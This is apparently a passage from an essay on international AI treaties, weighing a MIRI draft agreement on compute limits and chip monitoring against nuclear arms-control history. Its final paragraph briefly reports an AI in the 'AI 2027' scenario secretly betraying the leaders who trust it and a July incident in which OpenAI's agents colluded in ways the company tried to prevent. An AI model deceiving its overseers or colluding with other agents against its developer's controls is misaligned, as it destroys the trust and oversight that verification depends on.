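The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the closest thing to a Baruch Plan for AI that anyone has written out as a treaty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Governments would also monitor groups of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.

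The second limit is so low because a government could hide a thousand H100s in an ordinary building. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so a thousand would reach the training limit in 12 days, while 16 would need about two years. Enforcing a limit this low would require intrusive inspections, and Coe and Vaynman make the same argument about a complete ban on bombs.

The draft would also ban some research, which satellites and chip counts cannot detect. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but that better training methods could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. They propose reaching it in stages. The nuclear record suggests that this staged approach is the most realistic part of the plan, provided that each stage is worth having even if the next never comes, as the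 partial test ban of 1963 was.

The draft proposes a lower ceiling than *AI 2040* and offers less of the new wealth that might persuade governments to accept it. But negotiators could amend the draft clause by clause, which they couldn't do with a story. It could serve as groundwork, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report did, though it shares that report's weakness that only one side wrote it.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

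Supporters of international control of AI often look to nuclear history for models. Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that AI needed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, looks to the Baruch Plan of 1946. These models are very different, because the agency is much weaker than the body Baruch proposed.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model for governing AI depends on how it develops. A nuclear-style international regime could suit AI if it threatened broad harm, needed substantial resources, and depended on physical assets that governments could monitor. Genetic engineering would be a better guide if AI were dangerous but easy to obtain. If AI posed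 little risk, governments could copy the loose arrangements used for the internet. Vermeer advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

One AI model can pass through several of these categories. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which fits the nuclear comparison. Once a company publishes the finished model, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and no inspector can recall the copies. Nuclear-style controls would therefore have to work before publication. They would also have to keep up with the most advanced models as older ones became cheap to reproduce.

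Five differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter for the chance of a treaty.

*Private ownership* mostly makes agreement harder. The American government owned the bomb project in 1946, so it could offer to hand it over. Today it would first have to control companies with shareholders, lobbyists and customers. Vermeer argues that public bodies and private firms must work together on any technology this important. The White House accord could help if its auditors are independent, because they would be the first people with experience checking such companies. The chemical makers at Montreal supported limits once these applied to their competitors too, and some AI companies now ask for limits that cover the whole industry.

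The fast pace of AI could help or hinder an agreement. A definition that takes five years to negotiate could describe machines that nobody uses any more, which favours agreements that members can adjust, as they did the Montreal Protocol. Rapid progress could also frighten governments into acting. Bessent described one model's arrival in the spring of 2026 as "a step change", shortly before he proposed talks with China. But rapid progress also makes it more tempting for the stronger side to try to win outright, because it may think it needs to hold out for only another year.

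*Civilian value* is a serious obstacle. The nuclear shells that Bush gave up in 1991 had no civilian use, while businesses would lose a great deal if AI companies had to shut down data centres. Limits on future training would cost less than limits on use. Governments can also offer access to a useful technology as a reward for joining, but this had mixed results with nuclear technology. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons technology, although it also created much of the system that later restrained it.

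The *lack of a Hiroshima* makes the danger easier to deny. Ramez Naam can call superintelligence a made-up threat because nobody has seen one, and the Hugging Face breach did little to change that. But it also avoids a dispute like the one in 1946 over who should disarm first, because neither Washington nor Beijing has a superintelligence to give up. Governments find it easier to renounce weapons they have not yet deployed, as they did in Antarctica, though the continent mattered far less to them than AI does.

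AI might also help to negotiate or verify an agreement. A program could inspect records inside a data centre and report to the other government only whether they broke the rules, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. This would work only if both sides trusted the program and the machine it ran on. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders trust an AI that is secretly betraying them. The July breach is a reason for caution, because OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways the company had tried to prevent. For now, AI could safely help translate drafts or search satellite images, where people can check its work. If Trump and Xi meant what Bessent says they agreed in Shenzhen, they have already ruled out Davidson's idea of enforcement by machines that bomb data centres without human approval.
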